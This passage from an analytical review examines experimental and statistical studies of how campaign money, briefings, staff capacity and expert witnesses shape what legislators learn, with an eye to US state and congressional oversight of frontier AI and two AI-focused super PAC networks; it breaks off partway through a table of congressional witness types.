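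Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and a story raised it by 34 percent; the two framings did about equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain introduction, about 13 would have responded to either of the other emails.

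A click is weak evidence of learning. It shows only that someone in the office, quite possibly an intern, was interested enough to open a link. Webinar attendance shows only that someone was present. The control email also linked to a website instead of a story or fact sheet, so part of the gap may be due to the different links. Schiff and Schiff didn't test anyone's knowledge afterwards, and their measure would be the same for an office that read the fact sheet twice and one that closed it after ten seconds.

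Still, their result gives reason to doubt that better evidence will win attention on its merits. If a story about one arrest attracts as many offices as a fact sheet does, a well-funded network doesn't need good research to get noticed. Writing a moving story is usually cheaper than running a careful study, and the advertising firms that political committees already employ are good at it.

In their summary, Schiff and Schiff also report more engagement from legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and from legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law. The experiment did not randomize these traits, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. But if the pattern holds, free information disproportionately reaches offices that already have staff to read it. That would leave part-time legislatures more dependent on whoever visits in person.

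### Fifteen minutes on four bills

The best experiments on what legislators do with information concern veterans' bills rather than AI. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) spent two sessions as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a state legislature, a bipartisan group of members interested in military veterans. In the first session, in 2015, Zelizer prepared one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills and offered 76 legislators a private briefing on four of them, chosen at random for each legislator.

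All 76 agreed to a briefing. Zelizer said in an interview in Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that the briefings lasted about fifteen minutes. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying out after a student had taken a set number of courses. Students training as military officers had to take extra courses, so they lost the money a semester or two early. The report explained the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of at least $200,000 a year. It named the sponsors but took no side.

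Each legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, so Zelizer could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing to 912 without one. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills in the first group and 8.1 percent in the second, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). A 15-minute briefing therefore raised the cosponsorship rate by more than 60 percent, but Zelizer had to brief a legislator on about 19 bills to gain one extra cosponsorship.

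Legislators can take a public position by cosponsoring a bill they don't understand. The briefings might only have reminded them that a bill existed. Zelizer checked this by looking separately at bills that reached a floor debate, which would have made everyone aware of them. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the others (5.2 points).

Better evidence of learning comes from a bill with a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. The briefings seem to have lowered support for this bill, whereas they should have raised it if they worked only as reminders. About 62 percent of the legislators briefed on the bill cosponsored it, compared with about 78 percent of those who weren't. On the final vote, the figures were 76 and 93 percent. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 12 and 9 points, and Zelizer accepts that picking out one bill after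 the fact makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there.

The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have been withholding support because of a flaw that no longer existed. A single briefing can evidently leave someone with an accurate objection that has since become outdated. That would be a danger with AI, where a legislator who learned in the spring how developers test their models could be wrong about it by the autumn.

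The briefings also had the most effect on legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills, and hardly any on those who rarely did. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) concludes that information made legislators more polarised because it helped each of them act on leanings they already had. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbyists as helping their allies. It also means neutral information would not necessarily bring opponents closer on AI.

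In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose most among members who were not in the sponsor's party, though Zelizer couldn't say why. Discussing a bill with colleagues may therefore have an effect that a private briefing does not.

Briefing legislators on frontier AI oversight is much harder than briefing them on veterans' scholarships. The legislature in Zelizer's study was part-time and had few staff. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the chamber had no committee on veterans' issues, so Zelizer was often the only person explaining the subject. Few legislators want to be seen opposing veterans. In 2026, an office asking about AI model testing could hear from two wealthy networks, several companies and a number of academics. AI may also be losing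 the bipartisan character that made the caucus's work easy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) used early AI policy to study how partisan triggers can divide legislators over a subject that at first appeared bipartisan.

### From one legislator to the next

In Zelizer's legislature, most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Their assistants sat together in the front room and talked all day. Zelizer returned in 2016 with 16 more bills to test whether briefing one member also affected their officemates. This time, Zelizer randomized the briefings so that no two officemates received one on the same bill.

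Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* pooled the two years and adjusted for the popularity of the randomly selected bills. It estimated that briefing a legislator raised that legislator's cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9) and an officemate's by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6), so the true effects could plausibly be as low as 1 point or as high as 7 or 8. Nearly all of the effect on officemates occurred on bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members asked colleagues for advice when they were about to vote.

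In a summary for general readers, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) wrote that for every ten legislators whom a report convinced, eight officemates would follow. That figure is less precise than it sounds, since Zelizer told Grossmann it was about six in ten. The results also differed between the two years studied. The online appendix, *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer 2018), gives the effect on officemates as 0.0 points in the first year and 6.4 points in the second, with a standard error of 3.0. The evidence that information spreads between officemates therefore comes mainly from one session of one legislature.

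Some evidence from Congress points the same way. The political scientist Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. Fong thinks they were relying on someone who now knew more. If he is right, the selection effect could be larger than the number of seats that change hands suggests, because a newcomer, whether well or badly informed, would also influence the votes of others.

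In the second year of Zelizer's work, the caucus staffer briefed some legislators and an advocate for a veterans' interest group briefed others. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7, but both estimates have standard errors of nearly 4 points, so the difference is weak evidence that legislators discount what interested parties tell them. The advocate's briefings also appeared to affect officemates more than the people who attended them, which is hard to explain except as noise. If legislators do discount what interested parties tell them, buying access for a network's experts would do little for learning or for influence. Whether they do is an open question, and for AI it may be the most useful one that researchers could answer with a fairly cheap experiment.

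### Randomising the money

All these experiments randomly assigned a label or a piece of information. None randomly assigned campaign money, and none of the researchers measured what an office understood afterward. It is therefore hard to combine the findings into a chain in which donors get better meetings, meetings carry information, and information changes positions. The donors in the first experiment brought no technical briefing, and the briefer in the last had no money to spend. An office might well respond differently to someone who offers both money and a briefing.

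An experiment that filled the gap would need a political spender willing to assign part of its spending at random. Suppose a super PAC wants to run supportive advertising for 600 state legislators but can afford only 300. Researchers could match the 600 in pairs by party, committee, safety of seat and past work on AI, then toss a coin to decide which legislator in each pair gets the advertising. Some weeks later, scientists with no link to the super PAC would offer all 600 offices the same briefing on how developers test their models.

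The number of offices that accept would show whether the spending had changed their interest in outside information. To test what the offices understood, the researchers could ask an aide in each one to compare two drafts of an incident-reporting clause, one of which would let developers leave out near misses. Readers who did not know which offices had received advertising would score the answers. Over the following session, the researchers could count each office's requests to the legislature's research staff and check whether it had hired anyone with technical training.

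State legislatures suit this experiment better than Congress, which has too few offices. Suppose 20 percent of offices would accept the briefing without advertising. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent, the researchers would need about 290 offices in each group. For a rise to 25 percent, they would need about 1,090. Even if a spender randomly split all 435 House seats between the two groups, the researchers could reliably detect only a rise to about 32 percent or more.

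Advertising also affects who wins, so if the researchers studied only the winners, they would be comparing people who won with help to people who won without it. Those groups may differ in ability as well as in how the money affected them. The researchers could avoid this problem by taking their measurements before election day, or by using seats so safe that advertising could hardly change the result. To capture advertising's effect on who wins as well, they would have to follow every seat, whoever wins it.

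Deterrence would be harder to study than support. Researchers would have to choose at random which legislators faced attack advertisements, which could end someone's career, and few universities would approve such an experiment. Zelizer's rule of thumb is that experiments in legislatures should have the legislators' approval and participation, and no one could expect legislators to agree to this.

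The comparison group would also hear about the attacks. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers from across the country exchange bill language and notes on industry pressure. If a super PAC attacked one member of the chat, the others would soon know, and some might drop their own bills. Both groups would then be equally frightened, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the attack had no effect. Kalla and Broockman similarly note that donations may influence legislators who have not received any but hope to.

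Researchers could partly address this by exposing a larger share of legislators to spending in some states than in others, and by recording beforehand who talks to whom. If a few legislators in one state and many in another saw advertising, those who didn't see it should react more in the second state. But no such experiment could detect a fear that had already spread to every legislature in the country, because there would be no unaffected group to compare against.

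A more modest version would not intervene in elections. A nonprofit allied with one of the networks could invite offices to a briefing by its scientists and mention the allied super PAC in a randomly chosen subset of the invitations. Both versions of the invitation would be truthful. Afterwards the researchers would give every office, including those that declined, the same test on the incident-reporting clause. If mentioning the super PAC brought more senior people to the briefing but left the scores unchanged, the network's money would have increased attention to the briefing without adding much to what the offices learned.

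## Statistical studies of Congress: contributions, committee work and attention to analysis

Political scientists have also studied actual donations, by matching contribution records with what members of Congress said, asked and drafted in committee. But members who attract a lot of money differ from other members in many ways, and any of those differences might explain how they behave. Nearly all of this evidence concerns hard money.

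### Analysis in the Medicare hearings

*Buying Expertise* (Esterling 2007) is the study closest to the question of how election money affects what legislators learn about technical subjects. It examines how interest groups' hard-money contributions relate to the attention that members of congressional committees pay to policy analysis, using hearings on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. As with frontier AI, technical details determine what a Medicare law does, and few voters hear about them.

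Esterling first coded the sentences that members addressed to witnesses so that he could count them. *Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings* (Esterling and Park 2024) later reused his coding rules and published them with examples. The rules sort sentences into 20 categories, most of which fall under three headings. Falsifiable sentences make a general claim that research could check, such as that cataracts are a leading cause of poor eyesight. Opinion sentences state the speaker's beliefs or say what ought to happen. Anecdotal sentences describe only personal or local experience, such as what the hospitals in a member's own state are doing.

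These invented sentences show how the rules might apply to a hearing on AI. "A developer can raise a model's score on this test by allowing it more attempts" would be falsifiable. "America must lead the world in AI" would be an opinion, and "a clinic in my district uses AI to read X-rays" would be an anecdote.

The measure suits technical learning fairly well, because a member can score highly while arguing for either side. But a falsifiable sentence may still be false, and coders don't always agree. When a research assistant independently recoded 578 sentences for Esterling and Park, the two sets of codes matched 71 percent of the time, compared with the 32 percent expected by chance.

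Esterling then treated each member's analytical capacity as a latent variable. This is a trait that nobody can observe directly but that a researcher can infer from its effects, as an examiner infers a student's grasp of algebra from answers to many questions. In its simplest form, a model of this kind has two equations:

- analysis in hearings = a × capacity + other influences
- contributions = b × capacity + other influences

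Esterling found that members with more capacity do more analysis and also attract more money. These members also tended to stay out of discussions of the symbolic side of policy, the side that interests constituents.

His explanation is that groups prefer to give to members who can develop policies that work. Over the long term, he argues, this gives members a reason to improve their analytical abilities. If that is right, hard money does some good that its critics overlook. Esterling similarly argued in his earlier book, *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004), that interest groups can help Congress by encouraging it to assess research.

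### Which came first, the money or the expertise

The Medicare data support the first half of this argument much better than the second. They show money going to capable members, but Esterling only infers that the money also leads members to become more capable. The two equations above allow capacity to affect contributions but not the reverse. To test for this incentive, a researcher would have to measure the same members' capacity before and after donors began to reward it.

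Reverse causation is a problem in almost every study of political money. Suppose ten members of a committee study hard and ten don't. Donors give $50,000 to each of the first ten and $20,000 to each of the others, because they prefer to deal with members who can draft a clause correctly. A study comparing contributions with hearing transcripts would find that the better-funded members ask better questions, but those members might have studied just as hard without the money.

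A related problem is selection, where another factor determines both which members get the money and which do the work. A member whose district contains a large hospital has a reason to learn about Medicare, and the hospital's managers have a reason to donate to that member. The money and the learning would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The same would apply to a member with several AI companies in the district.

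Whether contributions reward expertise or merely follow it matters for campaign finance law, because if they reward it, tighter caps on contributions might leave members of Congress with less reason to learn. If contributions merely follow expertise, Congress could tighten the caps without losing expertise.

One way to reduce selection bias is to follow the same legislator over time. *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) does this with a difference-in-differences design, using more than 300,000 observations of candidates and committees from all 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2014. Suppose a legislator raises $10,000 from insurers before joining the insurance committee and $15,000 afterwards, while similar colleagues who didn't join go from $10,000 to $12,000. The estimated effect of the seat is $3,000, which is the legislator's $5,000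 rise minus the colleagues' $2,000 rise. The legislator's charm, wealth or ideology can't explain that $3,000 if it stayed the same throughout, but something else that changed at the same time could.

Fouirnaies and Hall found that interest groups give more to legislators who join committees that matter to the groups' business, and also give to those who control the process. Joining the Rules committee, which decides how a chamber will consider bills, brought in more money than joining the committees in charge of spending or taxes. To isolate the effect of the power to assign colleagues to committees, Fouirnaies and Hall studied reforms that moved this power from one leadership post to another. Gaining it raised contributions more than the average seat on a relevant committee did.

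If AI donors behave in the same way, some of their money will go to the leaders who decide which members sit on a technology committee. That could affect which members learn about the technology, even if no one lobbies the committee, because those who get seats have a reason to study the subject.

### What donors pay for

The same method helps test Esterling's argument, because it can show whether donors value a member's knowledge or the member's position. Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, tracked the personal donations of 401,557 directors and executives at 14,807 American companies from 1999 to 2018. Corporate leaders were 11 percent more likely to donate to a member of Congress once that member joined a committee relevant to their company.

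The whole increase came from donations to the majority party. Majority members on a relevant committee were 20 percent more likely to receive a donation, while the estimated effect for minority members was zero, with little uncertainty. Committee chairs gained even more. The change came as soon as a member joined or left the committee, and not before.

This fits poorly with the idea that donors reward expertise. When their party loses the House, a member who has spent ten years on health policy knows as much about it as before but can do much less for a company. Teso's donors seem to have cared about what a member could do for them. Similarly, Fouirnaies and Hall describe research by Grimmer and Powell, who found that donors stopped giving to House members who had lost their seats on relevant committees, even though those members still had their expertise. Kalla and Broockman read this pattern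 as a sign of a "spot market for access", in which donors pay for what a legislator can offer now. Such a market is a poor way to reward expertise, which takes years to build.

Esterling could still be right about members who hold equal power. Among the majority members of one committee, donors may well prefer those who understand the subject, and House members who are more effective at passing laws do raise more from business PACs. But members would then have an incentive to get the committee seat first and learn the subject afterwards, and those outside the relevant committees would have little incentive to learn it at all.

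Some donors also turn to members who know less about their industry, because the members who know most can't see everyone who wants to meet them. Business lobbying has grown much faster than the time members have for it, and Congress has fewer policy staff than it used to. Between 1990 and 2020, House members raised about $12,300 more from business PACs for each additional business field in which they introduced bills. Over roughly the same period, the typical member went from introducing bills in 5.5 policy fields to 7.2.

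These figures come from comparing the same members at different times, which removes some of the selection bias. They don't show whether the contributions or the new bills came first, since a PAC may have encouraged the bills or given money after noticing them. Introducing a bill in a new field is also much easier than mastering the field. If AI donors have few allies in Congress, members might respond by sponsoring AI bills that lobbyists drafted, and each office would have one more subject to spread its aides across.

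Teso found that executives give more to members on committees relevant to their companies than to other members, but could attribute only 13 percent of that gap to influence-seeking. Teso treats this as a lower bound, because a member can help a company in ways unrelated to committees. Even so, attributing the whole gap to influence-seeking could overstate its role almost eightfold.

The findings also bear on how far an AI executive's personal gift is personal. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argued that contributions are a form of political participation and consumption, not an attempt to buy policy. Teso's evidence qualifies this without overturning it. Teso estimates that corporate leaders gave $20 million over the period that they would not have given if they had not sought influence. That is equal to more than half of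 the $37.6 million that their companies' PACs gave to members, but only about 6 percent of what the executives gave to members on relevant committees. We can't tell from these averages why Greg Brockman gave millions to Leading the Future, but they do suggest that a gift can be both personal and in the company's interest.

The studies in this group use careful designs to measure how a committee seat affects the contributions a legislator receives. They leave out the effect that matters for technical learning, which is how contributions affect what a legislator does.

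### Three bills in the House

*Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) tried to measure how contributions affect the work members put into a bill in committee. Earlier research had found little sign that contributions changed votes on the House floor. Hall and Wayman thought it had looked at the wrong behaviour, because floor votes are public and constrained by party, ideology and constituents, so donors can rarely change them. Members have far more freedom over how much time and staff they put into a bill. A group could therefore gain more by getting a sympathetic member to work hard than by trying to convert an opponent, and the best place for this is in committee, where members write most of the details.

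They studied three bills from the early 1980s. For each, they interviewed the committee aides who had handled it and reviewed records of the committee's drafting sessions. They gave each member a participation score based on six activities: attending, voting, speaking, offering amendments, helping to write the bill or a substitute for it, and negotiating behind the scenes.

| Bill and House committee | What was at stake | Whose money they measured | Result for likely allies |
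|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy Stabilization Act, Agriculture, 1982 | A lower support price for milk | Dairy PACs | More money went with clearly more participation |
| Job Training Partnership Act, Education and Labor, 1982 | A programme costing $4–5 billion a year | Labour unions, minus national business groups | More money went with clearly more participation |
| Natural Gas Market Policy Act, Energy and Commerce, 1983–84 | Deregulation of gas prices | Gas producers and their allies, minus interstate pipelines and distributors | The same pattern, slightly weaker |

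Hall and Wayman used interest-group ratings of members' voting records to separate likely allies from likely opponents. On the dairy and job training bills, increasing contributions from the lowest level to the highest raised an ally's participation by about a quarter of the scale. On both bills, money had a larger effect than a seat on the subcommittee that handled the bill. Money to likely opponents had a negligible effect or made them slightly less active, so the evidence that contributions discourage opponents from participating is much weaker.

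The effect is impressively large, especially since these were prominent bills, on which a donor should have had less room to influence anyone. But reverse causation is a particular danger here, because a group may give to the members it expects to be active on a bill. Hall and Wayman addressed this with two-stage least squares. They predicted each member's contributions from other facts about the member, then checked whether the predicted amounts were correlated with participation. This removes reverse causation only if at least one of those facts affects participation through contributions alone. Such facts are hard to find in politics. Seniority, for instance, brings in money but also makes it easier to participate.

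Hall and Wayman also acknowledge that contributions go along with a group's other efforts. A dairy PAC that gives generously probably also employs lobbyists who supply technical information, draft amendments and write talking points. Hall and Wayman's estimate therefore captures the combined effect of money and this help, which Hall and Deardorff later called a legislative subsidy. The help, rather than the money, could teach an office about a technology it is trying to understand.

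Participation is also an imperfect measure of learning. A member who offers three amendments that the dairy industry wrote scores higher than a colleague who reads every report but says little. Still, a member who negotiates the details of a bill for weeks probably learns something about it. The most likely effect, as the subsidy theory would predict, is that a donor's allies learn more, mostly from material that suits the donor.

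### Whose experts members hear

Requests for meetings with members of Congress rarely leave a public record, but federal law requires lobbyists for foreign governments and companies to report their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions to the Justice Department. Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, used machine learning to find requests for access in thousands of these reports from 1998 to 2019 and classify each request as successful or not.

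The lobbyists sought access almost exclusively from members they had given money to. Those who had given were also more likely to get access, and more likely to see the member instead of an aide, but only when the member was in their party and had similar views. Kalla and Broockman could not have detected this difference between parties in their experiment, because they approached members of only one party.

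Liu does not claim that the contributions caused the access. Lobbyists rarely approached members they hadn't funded, so there were few such requests for comparison, and those may have been unusual in other ways. A lobbyist might also give to an old friend who would have taken the meeting anyway. Kalla and Broockman's study is much smaller, but it used random assignment, which removes this kind of selection, so it is better evidence that being a donor matters. Liu's records come from actual lobbying, though, and they suggest that a contribution does little to help a lobbyist gain access to an opponent.

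In public hearings, members can question experts from the other side without inviting them. To see whether they do, Esterling and Park drew a random sample of 29 Medicare hearings held between 2000 and 2003, with 67 witnesses and 87 committee members, and counted the sentences of each type that every member addressed to every witness. On average, a member directed only 1.2 falsifiable sentences at a given witness, and most members asked most witnesses nothing.

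Members put their falsifiable questions mainly to witnesses whose views were close to their own. The estimates imply that, on a scale where most members fall between −1 and 1, a witness half a point away from a member got roughly half as many falsifiable sentences as one who shared the member's position. The ratio was about a quarter for witnesses from universities, foundations and think tanks, who probably had the most to teach.

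This result calls for caution because witnesses don't vote on bills, so Esterling and Park had to infer their positions, partly from the pattern of questions itself. Their method can place witnesses only if members' questions depend in some way on shared views. The result also depends on the choice of method, since the relationship disappeared when they used a conventional one that put members and witnesses on a single left-right scale. They have a good argument for preferring the more flexible method, because Medicare experts differed mainly over the balance between cost and quality, and the wording of the witnesses' testimony supports this.

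It is also unclear why members favoured like-minded witnesses. Members may have trusted these witnesses more as sources of information, or just liked talking to them. The number of opinion sentences also fell with distance, which is hard to explain if members were only looking for reliable facts.

This complicates the encouraging finding in *Buying Expertise*, because a member can be highly analytical and still gather analysis from only one side. That would be a serious weakness in the oversight of frontier AI. If members who trust developers put their technical questions only to developers' witnesses, and members who distrust developers question only the critics, then those able to spot a flaw in a safety test have little reason to look for one in evidence that suits their views.

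### Two networks in place of many donors

Esterling's argument suggests that AI money could improve Congress's understanding of AI, but only if several assumptions hold. If donors want members who can write workable policy, then more donors who care about AI should mean more members who understand it. However, Esterling was writing about hard money from interest groups, before super PACs existed.

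The networks would have to value a legislator's capability separately from agreement with their positions. Leading the Future and Public First choose candidates mainly by their position on AI regulation. A member who studies computing thresholds closely might conclude that both networks are wrong about them. Esterling had this kind of capable legislator in mind, but neither network would have much reason to help such a member, and one of them might pay for attacks. Capability could still matter among candidates who already agree with a network. A member who can steer a complicated preemption bill through committee is worth more to Leading the Future than one who will only vote for it.

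The number of donors matters too. Hospitals, doctors, insurers and drug companies all have their own stakes in Medicare, so a member who reaches a conclusion that insurers dislike can lose the insurers' money and keep the rest. This is much harder in AI policy, where there are two large donor networks.

Donors also need a way to recognise expertise. An interest group that follows Medicare can watch members at hearings for years before deciding whom to fund. Super PACs often spend on open seats and primaries, where many candidates have never sat on a congressional committee. Some have a record in state legislatures, but for the others a questionnaire or a speech may be the only evidence available.

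PACs and super PACs also differ in which members they can reward. A PAC can give money to any member, including one in a safe seat who wants it to help party colleagues. A super PAC's advertising is worth little to members in safe seats, even though some of them are senior enough to have more influence than anyone over an AI law. An AI company's ordinary PAC, giving capped sums to members of the relevant committees at every election, would be much more like the donors Esterling studied than a super PAC is.

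Super PACs may even encourage the kind of talk that the more capable members avoided. Lobbyists notice whether a member understands how Medicare pays hospitals, but most voters respond to simpler messages, and super PACs spend their donors' money on advertisements for voters. A candidate who expects those advertisements has good reason to prepare a strong line about children or China, and less reason to learn how AI developers test their models.

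The two networks probably reward expertise only weakly, if at all. Any reward would mostly affect which allies they help, and would do little to make an undecided member start learning about AI.

Researchers could test this by repeating Esterling's analysis on AI hearings. Coding every sentence by hand is slow, but software can now do part of it. *What Is Being Argued (WIBA)?* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies automated methods to arguments in congressional committee hearings. A member can argue without analysing anything, so someone would still have to check that the software had picked out falsifiable claims about how AI systems and tests work.

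With that measure, researchers could test whether members' questions changed more after Leading the Future's launch in August 2025 among those who faced spending than among similar members who didn't. The comparison would control for lasting differences between members, but not for how the networks chose their targets. A member who was about to become more active on AI may have attracted the spending for that reason. Any link between cryptocurrency super PACs and later votes on cryptocurrency bills has the same problem.

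Close elections offer a cleaner comparison for the selection effect, because the result is nearly random when a candidate backed by a network wins or loses by a fraction of a percent. Researchers could compare the hearing questions of members who narrowly won with such backing to those of members who narrowly beat a backed candidate. Each election produces only a handful of contests that close, though, and some winners won't join a committee that deals with AI, so a reliable answer would need data from several elections.

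## Surveys and records of staff, witnesses and legislators' time

Members of Congress seldom do their own technical work. When a member asks a company a sharp question about how it tests its models, an aide has probably read the bill, called people who know the subject and drafted the question. Surveys, payroll records and witness lists show who does this work, how long they stay and whom they listen to. Only a little of this evidence concerns election money directly, and most of it shows how much expertise a legislature has of its own and therefore how much it depends on whoever offers to help.

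### Who does the technical work

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent full-time staff, many of whom answer constituents or deal with the press. A few legislative assistants split all the policy subjects, so the aide who covers AI may also cover taxes and farming. Committee aides can specialise more, and they organise the hearings. Both groups can turn to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions in confidence, and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They also get help from people Congress doesn't pay, including lobbyists, witnesses and visiting fellows paid by outside organisations.

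The House had 8,831 staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023). The number of staff rose by less than 5 percent while the country's population grew by about half. Many staff have also moved from committees to personal offices, where aides have less chance to spend years on one subject.

House staffing began to fall again in 2025, after two years of flat budgets. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan counted about 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025. Offices have filled some of the gap with interns. They had more than 5,750 in 2025, but only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it. Awan founded the company that supplies these figures, though they come from public payroll records. An office's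 AI specialist is unlikely to be a staff assistant, but many legislative assistants started in that job, so the House is training fewer of the people it will later need.

Congressional staff who do get trained often leave. House staff turnover was 55 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020, according to *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* (Hetrick, 2023), a report for LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff. The House then raised office budgets by 21 percent, but turnover in 2022 was still the second highest since at least 2001. In 2025, LegiStorm's turnover index was 0.72 for the House and 0.29 for the Senate (LegiStorm, 2026). The index weights departures by salary, so these figures aren't the shares of staff who left. Some of the 2025 turnover came from Republican aides joining the new administration.

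Pay is one reason staff leave Congress. The median House legislative assistant earned $78,605 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). An AI company would pay a good engineer several times that. LegiStorm counted a record 866 members and aides who moved from Congress to lobbying in 2025, and 125 lobbyists who moved to Congress. Moves to lobbying typically rise in the year after a presidential election, but the 2025 count still exceeded the previous record of 777, set in 2007.

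Nobody publishes a count of aides with scientific training. Bill Foster of Illinois, who has a doctorate in physics, and Jay Obernolte of California, who has a master's degree in AI, are unusual among members of Congress. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices on management, 81 percent of senior aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, and 24 percent were very satisfied with their access. Aides may lack time and money more than ability, as LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) concluded, drawing on a survey sent to more than 12,000 people.

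Lobbyists are much more plentiful. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on AI, counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI issues at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 total is more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists and nearly seven for each member of Congress. The count is broad. It includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and someone who mentioned AI once among twenty other subjects counts as much as a specialist. Still, an aide who wants help with an AI bill can get it quickly, most likely from business. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings. Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of Leading the Future, had 42 lobbyists working at least partly on AI.

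### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies. Committees could ask it for reports, and its staff helped them find the right scientists and make sense of experts who disagreed. The office had about 140 staff and cost roughly $22 million a year, less than Leading the Future raised from its two largest pairs of donors. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, elected on a promise to shrink the government, ended the office's funding.

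The committees that lost this help called in fewer outside scientists afterwards, Ban, Park and You found in *How Are Politicians Informed?* They compared the two House committees that had used the office most (Science, and Energy and Commerce) with the committees that had hardly used it. Before the closure, about 7.3 percent of witnesses came from universities and think tanks. Afterwards, the two committees' invitations to such witnesses fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees, and they stayed lower in the next two Congresses.

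Ban and colleagues think that finding and preparing a scientific witness takes staff who know the field. That is plausible, but two committees are a small sample, and a new chair with different tastes could have produced a similar drop. The House also cut committee staff sharply in the same year. If their explanation is right, a network that sends its AI scientists to an understaffed office doesn't replace what the Office of Technology Assessment did, because the office still has nobody who can judge whether those scientists are any good.

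GAO has taken over part of the work. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which grew from about 50 people to more than 100 and has published several assessments of AI. CRS has about 600 staff to cover every subject Congress deals with, down from 679 in 2010. Neither agency's budget is secure. A House bill in 2025 would have cut GAO's funding roughly in half, although the law Congress eventually passed left it about level.

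### What senior aides know, and whom they hear from

The most direct survey evidence of what aides know is about voters. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes invited the chief of staff and legislative director in every House and Senate office to take a survey for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). They received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Democratic offices employed 43 percent of these senior aides but sent slightly over half the replies. The respondents otherwise resembled senior aides in general.

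The survey asked each aide what share of the member's constituents supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion polls. The guesses were poor. Ninety-one percent of aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides who had worked in Congress longer did no better. A close race didn't help much either, since Republican aides who expected their member to win by only two points were still wrong about support for background checks by about 43 points.

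Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups judged public opinion less accurately. So did aides to members who got a larger share of their contributions from the industries concerned. These correlations don't show that the groups misled anyone. Most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of business and ideology. On issues where the public leans to the right, relying on liberal groups might make aides just as inaccurate.

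To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used a list experiment, a method for asking about things people may not want to admit. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and reported how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The first half counted 2.84 items on average and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of aides would have counted the extra item.

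Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues present this as 45 percent of aides changing their opinion about legislation after a contribution, which goes beyond the question they asked. An aide can gain a new perspective from a donor group without changing sides, and the contribution may have had nothing to do with it. The standard error is 27 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly all aides. The estimate is also ambiguous evidence on technical learning, because a good briefing may give an aide a new perspective too.

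The survey measures what aides know about public opinion. An aide can be wrong about what voters think of background checks and still know a great deal about guns. Researchers could adapt the method to AI by asking aides factual questions about how developers test their models, then comparing the scores of offices that hear mostly from one network with those that hear from both or neither.

When aides rated what shaped their advice to members, worry about a primary opponent came last. This is a reason to doubt that fear of a primary determines an office's daily work on policy, although aides may not like to admit to such worries, and in 2016 no super PAC was attacking anyone over AI.

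*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, concluded from interviews and a survey of congressional staff that offices also seek stakeholders' opinions themselves, besides hearing from groups that contact them. Election spending could affect whom they ask. An aide who has seen a network's name on advertisements all spring may think of it first when an AI bill arrives, even if the network never requests a meeting.

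### Who testifies

Public hearings leave better records than private meetings. Ban and colleagues classified most of the 755,540 witnesses who testified at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They also compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that explored a subject before the committee had a bill.

| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses | When the hearing is about a specific bill |
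|---|---|---|
| Federal agency officials | 25.0% | Smaller share |
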